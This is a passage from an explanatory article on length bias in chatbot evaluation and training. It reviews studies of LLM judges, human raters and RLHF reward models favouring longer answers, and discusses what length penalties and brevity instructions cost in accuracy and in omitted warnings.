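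Formatting had a larger effect than padding on four of the five judges. Long answers usually have more headings and lists, so a preference for formatting can look like a preference for length. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the same pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Asking the judges to analyse the answers step by step before deciding raised four judges' scores for preferring padding and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. None of the remedies Soumik tried reduced the preference in every judge.

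Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested three small Qwen 3 models with and without "thinking", or reasoning before the verdict. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better and had another model make the worse answer wordier. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 83.5% for consistency with thinking and 73.9% without it.

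These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. Neither answer in Soumik's pairs is better, so a judge has little basis for choosing except length and polish. In the pairs used by Jayarao and colleagues, one answer is wrong or worse, so a judge that is good at finding the error can resist the padding. Thinking improved the same model's accuracy even more without added padding, from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks. With the worse answer padded, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.9% and from 88.3% to 95.1%. The samples differ, so these figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that thinking made the model a better judge in general, with no sign that it reduced length bias in particular.

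The kind of padding matters as well:

| What the researchers did to the longer answer | Correct verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it three times | The shorter one | GPT-4 usually chose the shorter one |
| Filled it with unrelated details | The ordinary one | GPT-4 usually chose the ordinary one |
| Elaborated on it fluently without new facts | A tie | Three of five judges leaned towards the longer one |
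| Made a worse answer wordier | The better one | A small model did so more often when it reasoned first |

Judges can evidently recognise crude padding. Fluent elaboration is harder for them to discount, and it's also what chatbots usually produce.

### What people prefer

In the largest study of human raters, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 votes cast on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. They used a language model to score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how the vote was affected by accuracy, length, formatting and which model wrote the answer.

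With the other factors held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer, or about three times as long judging by the spread of lengths, won 60% of the time. An answer with a perfect accuracy score beat one that scored 7 57% of the time, so tripling an answer's length helped it slightly more than correcting minor errors. Serious errors mattered much more, since an answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 73% of the time. Formatting doesn't explain the preference for length, because its average effects were small. A table, for example, raised an answer's chance of winning to 54%.

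Fradkin and colleagues held accuracy fixed but not completeness. Two answers can both score 10 for accuracy when one covers twice as much of what the user needs, so even the 60% figure reflects useful additions as well as padding and does not measure bias alone.

The longer answer's share rose to 66% for some kinds of question. The researchers estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, though some of them may only have wanted a short answer on that occasion. The preference for longer answers is weaker in other collections of votes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

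Ratings of single answers show the same preference as votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a collection from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated up to four models' answers to the same message from 1 to 100. Longer answers got higher ratings, but the median answer had only 57 words. Another 50 words will often add something useful to an answer that short, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would prefer 450 words to 400.

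Chen and colleagues also found that length counted for less in the ratings of people whose comments had asked for shorter answers, even when those comments came from earlier conversations. People's survey answers about the importance of general qualities such as helpfulness and factuality did not predict how much length mattered to them. A developer who wants to know how long a user likes answers to be should therefore ask about length directly.

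*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment on people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents, such as a memo on a merger or an outline of a reply brief, at three levels of quality, and the better version was almost always longer. Twelve lawyers compared pairs of these documents. The researchers then took 300 of the pairs and replaced the weaker document with a new one that was longer than the better document by as much as the old one had been shorter, and the lawyers judged the pairs again. If the better memo had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new weaker memo had about 1,300.

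The lawyers chose the better document 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% after it. If length helps the longer document as much as it hurts the shorter one, the effect of length is half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. The better document's remaining advantage is the midpoint of the two figures, 57.0%, minus 50%, or 7.0 points. On this estimate, length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference.

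Yang and colleagues caution that this may not be bias, because the new, longer documents may contain more useful analysis. But in the original comparisons, the lawyers were no more likely to choose the better document when it was over 960 words longer than when it was under 340 words longer. This suggests they used a rule of thumb, because if extra words had mattered mainly for the analysis in them, a larger difference in length should have had a larger effect.

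There is also some evidence that people want short answers. The participants at Fraunhofer preferred concise replies to GPT-4's wordier ones, and in the Copilot study longer responses were associated with lower satisfaction. Both studies are small, but they differ from Arena in that the Fraunhofer question concerned a passage from the participants' own intranet and the Copilot users had a task to finish.

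### Choosing an answer and living with it

Studies that compare people's choice between two displayed answers with their satisfaction after using one are hard to find, but there are reasons to expect a difference. When two answers appear side by side, people can easily notice any extra point that the shorter one lacks. A user who sees only the shorter answer may not miss it. Length also inconveniences voters less than users. Someone on Arena can skim both answers and vote for the one that looks more thorough, but someone following instructions with a spray bottle in one hand has to find the next step.

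The difference could also go the other way. A voter who finds the vinegar warning tedious might be grateful for it once the bottles are open. An experiment could settle this by asking some people to choose between the two versions and giving others only one to use. Researchers would then measure whether the second group completed the task, how long it took and how they felt afterwards.

### What a separate efficiency score adds

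A developer can't tell from a single preference whether to shorten a long answer. Suppose the longer of two replies about mould wins 60% of the votes. Raters could vote this way whether the extra words give the history of grout or a necessary warning. The developer should cut the history if the shorter reply is complete without it, but keep the warning if the shorter reply lacks it.

Separate scores for effectiveness and efficiency distinguish the two cases. In the first, the replies differ only in efficiency. In the second, the longer reply scores much higher on effectiveness and only slightly lower on efficiency. Separate scores also keep the trade-off between the two visible, whereas the length-controlled win rate builds it into a regression.

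This works only if the efficiency score measures surplus text. A rater who subtracts a point for every hundred words has replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones. Raters must also be able to apply the criterion, and people agreed on how tiring a reply was no more often than by chance. Detailed criteria don't guarantee accurate ratings either. When the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* scored documents against expert rubrics, the better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, whereas they picked it 66.9% of the time when choosing directly between two. Some of that gap must come from length helping the direct choices, but the rubrics were clearly not sensitive enough. Raters will probably judge efficiency better by marking the words to cut than by giving a general impression.

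## Why models write long answers, and what shortening them costs

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to compare them. If raters mildly prefer longer answers, training on their ratings can therefore make answers longer for everyone.

### How choices between answers become longer answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, and has three steps:

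1. **Collect choices.** People, or a model judge, see two answers to the same question and pick one.
2. **Train a reward model.** This second model gives any answer a numerical score, called the reward. Developers adjust it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. **Train the language model.** It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

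The standard formula for the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)), where *R* is the reward. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the longer answer about 0.41 higher. Step 3 then rewards the extra length every time, so the model may almost always write the long version, even though raters chose the short one 40% of the time.

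Length is also easy to detect. To notice that a reply about mould lacks a warning about vinegar, a reward model needs some chemistry.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much training relied on length. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and artificial conversations (RLCD). Lengths are in tokens.

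| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the earlier model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the earlier model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. These models did about as well as those trained in the ordinary way.

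Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the earlier model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while training on length alone gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and a higher win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the earlier model ruled out empty repetition, so the trained model had to reach the target length by describing things more fully.

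Raters favoured longer answers only slightly in all three collections, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models had evidently amplified a small tendency. Developers' methods have changed a lot since 2023, so these figures are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how much it lengthens answers today.

### Other explanations

Models also learn length from the examples they imitate before preference training. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025), imitation made a small model's answers 49% longer, and ordinary preference training then barely changed their length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, reports that models that handle both images and text became more concise when developers curated their training data. Little of this came from the models refusing more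 often, since refusals explained at most 1.8% of the difference in length.

Another explanation is that a model has to write one reply for a reader it knows little about. OpenAI published an answer from GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier default model in ChatGPT, to someone who wanted a talkative coworker to stop. The answer offered five scripts, from a polite redirection to a firmer request, while a friend who knew the coworker could have suggested just one. It ended by asking what the coworker was like.

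Models may also hedge because a company can be blamed if a missing warning leads to a user's injury, while nobody measures the few seconds each reader loses to an unnecessary one. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Rubrics can also encourage overlong answers if developers use them as training rewards. If a rubric gives points for coverage and deducts none for unnecessary material, adding a paragraph might raise the score with no risk of lowering it.

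In the YapBench results, no single cause explains the wordiness of both GLM-4.5 and GPT-5. GLM-4.5 was wordy even on simple factual questions, where readers' needs hardly differ and caveats are unnecessary, so its wordiness looks more like a habit from training. GPT-5 was wordy mainly when a message was vague, as would be expected if it were writing for several possible readers.

### Changing the reward

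The simplest change to training is a length penalty. Singhal and colleagues tried this version:

New reward = *R* + (1 − length ÷ *N*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the maximum length the developer wants, and *σ* is the typical spread of the rewards. Suppose *N* is 400 words and *σ* is 1. Deleting 14 words then raises the reward by 14/400, or 0.035, whether those words are the warning about vinegar or a detail about medieval mortar. Keeping the warning gives a higher reward only if it adds more than 0.035 to the reward model's score. How well a penalty works therefore depends on how accurately the reward model scores content.

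The penalty was hard to use. On two of the three collections, training failed because the reward didn't rise. On RLCD, average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the preference data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's bias toward longer answers, but its accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model had learned little apart from length.

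Newer methods try to separate length from content. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one called ODIN, which splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length, then discards the length part when training the language model. Another method, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses for comparison, estimates how much of each reward depends on length and subtracts that amount. Such corrections may make reward models less accurate. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier ones did, because they ignored cases where people have good reason to prefer a longer answer.

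Kim, Oh and Lee instead created new training examples in which only length or only content changes. They took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in two ways:

- **Same content, different length.** It added or removed filler and repeated sentences, or paraphrased the answer.
- **Same length, different content.** It removed, replaced or elaborated on details.

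A small classifier then checked whether the rewritten answers kept the original meaning where they were supposed to.

Suppose the reward model scores a long reply, A, higher than a shorter one, B. The researchers compare B with A′, which has A's content at B's length. If B now scores higher, the original preference was probably due to length. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of such comparisons reversed the preference, and 47% of pairs met this criterion. They had selected only pairs in which the longer answer had won, so the rate among ordinary pairs could be quite different.

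For the biased pairs, they trained the reward model to prefer B to A′. They also trained it to prefer A to A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. Without the second kind of example, the model could learn simply to mark down wordy answers.

One weakness is that no person checked whether B was better than A′. The new label came from the reward model's comparison of the two at equal length. If the rewriting dropped a warning from A and the classifier didn't detect the omission, the reward model might learn the wrong preference.

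The researchers then used the retrained reward model to train a language model with 3 billion parameters. The win rates are against Llama 2 7B Chat, a larger model from a newer generation.

| Training | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
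| Retrained reward model | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

With the retrained reward model, answers were 45% shorter than with the ordinary one, and their win rate rose by about 4 percentage points. The length-controlled win rate almost doubled, but it estimates how well short answers would do if they were longer, so the uncorrected rise is a more cautious measure of the improvement.

The reward model's own test results make this success hard to explain. Its average accuracy in choosing the better of two answers rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is about chance, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. In a separate test on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, it chose the shorter answer 49.3% of the time, up from 24.9%. So it had stopped favouring long answers but was no better than chance at identifying good ones. The test on shorter answers couldn't reveal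 a bias towards short answers, because the shorter one was always correct.

Correcting for length may also increase the effect of other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias redirects training pressure to others. For example, a model no longer rewarded for extra paragraphs might add headings and bold text, which many model judges also favour.

### Telling a model to be brief

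Telling a model to be brief requires no new training. A user can put the instruction in a question, or a developer can put it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. But this doesn't always work. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned models consistently struggled to follow explicit instructions about length.

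When models do follow instructions to be brief, they may invent more facts. The French company Giskard tests models for these inventions, known as hallucinations, with a benchmark called Phare. Its report *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) found that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most models less reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for resisting hallucination fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%.

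Dora suggests that a model needs room to reject a false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. But some corrections are short. "The Eurostar leaves from St Pancras, not Waterloo" is eight words long, shorter than many wrong answers would be. The models may instead have treated the request for brevity as a request for a direct answer without argument. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, and both models are now old.

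Brevity can also improve accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then gave seven of the models these problems again, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The four large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim argues that the large models had elaborated until they introduced errors.

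Hakim measured the 26-point gain in accuracy on problems chosen because large models did badly on them, which left plenty of room to improve, so brevity wouldn't necessarily help as much in general. On the other 92% of problems, the same limit might have turned right answers into wrong ones. Brevity also didn't narrow the gap in reading comprehension, where the model has to combine information from several sentences. These models reasoned in the visible answer, so the limit shortened their reasoning too. A current model that reasons before it answers could do so at length and still reply in one line.

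On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to reduce verbosity to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests later found a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The company says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the word limits may not account for the whole drop. A developer can test a limit for weeks and still miss the harm if the tests don't cover the tasks where it occurs.

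Shorter answers may also leave things out, though this can be hard to measure. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tests MinimalLM, a method that gives each answer a target length without retraining the model. An automatic judge rated 22.9% of the shortened answers as lacking requested information, against 12.6% of ordinary ones, but its ratings agreed poorly with manual checks (kappa 0.26). In a small manually checked sample, none of 24 MinimalLM answers was incomplete, compared with 16 of 24 produced without the method's guardrails.

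A fixed target can even create padding. In one category, the ordinary answer had only 183 tokens, and MinimalLM made it 42% longer.

### What developers said in 2026

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March update to ChatGPT reduced unnecessary caveats, and another two weeks later reduced teasers such as "If you want…". In late May, the company promised fewer replies that were too long or had too many bullet points.

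The only figure for length, a 30.2% reduction in words, came with the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant earlier that month. In OpenAI's announcement it describes a single example, the question about the talkative coworker, but eWeek reported it as if it applied to answers in general.

In that example, the new answer still had five scripts but dropped a list of things not to do, such as relying on hints. OpenAI acknowledged that the older answer was more complete, but considered it overbuilt for a casual question. That seems reasonable, since the new answer kept the main warning, which was not to tell the coworker to "quit yapping".

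OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law. So a developer can make a model more concise and more accurate in the same update. OpenAI changed the model in other ways too, so brevity may not have caused the improvement. If the figure counts hallucinated claims per answer, some of the drop could also come from answers containing fewer claims overall.

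By contrast, a later update aimed to give more complete answers to prompts with several conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want*.

A newer model can be wordier than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model gives longer answers than earlier Opus models and often writes longer documents. Lowering its "effort" setting reduces how much it thinks but doesn't reliably shorten what it writes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the company's latest models are less verbose overall, with Opus 5 as an exception. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra "tends toward detailed, formatted responses". These guides give no average lengths, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences are.

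Both companies leave much of the adjustment to the developers who build products with their models. OpenAI offers a verbosity setting for GPT-5.5 that defaults to medium, though low is a better starting point for concise replies. Anthropic recommends giving Opus 5 an explicit instruction, such as to keep caveats short and spend most of the response on the main answer.

### Filler, corrections and warnings

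The wording of such instructions can affect which warnings a model gives. Anthropic asks for short caveats in its sample, which allows a 14-word warning about vinegar. In one of its sample prompts for GPT-6, OpenAI tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings "due to hypothetical risk". That makes sense for the agents OpenAI wrote it for, which interrupt their work too often. In a household advice app, the same instruction could lead the model to omit the vinegar warning, because the risk is hypothetical until the user mentions vinegar.

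Whether a cut is harmless depends on what the reader would do without the words:

| What the cut removes | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "Great question!" | The reader saves a second |
| Repetition | A summary of the bleach instructions | The reader loses nothing if the first version was clear |
| Alternatives | A firmer script for the talkative coworker | Some readers have to ask again |
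| An exception | Eggs take longer at high altitude | A cook in the mountains gets a runny egg |
| A correction | The Eurostar leaves from St Pancras | The traveller goes to the wrong station |
| A warning | Don't mix bleach with vinegar | Someone may breathe in toxic gas |

A word limit doesn't distinguish these cases. An instruction that does might read: "Leave out introductions, repetition and closing offers. Always correct a false assumption and warn of serious dangers, in one sentence each." None of the experiments above compared an instruction like this with a plain request to be brief, but a developer could easily do so. The test questions should include false premises and dangers the user doesn't mention, because ordinary questions alone would mostly show the time saved.
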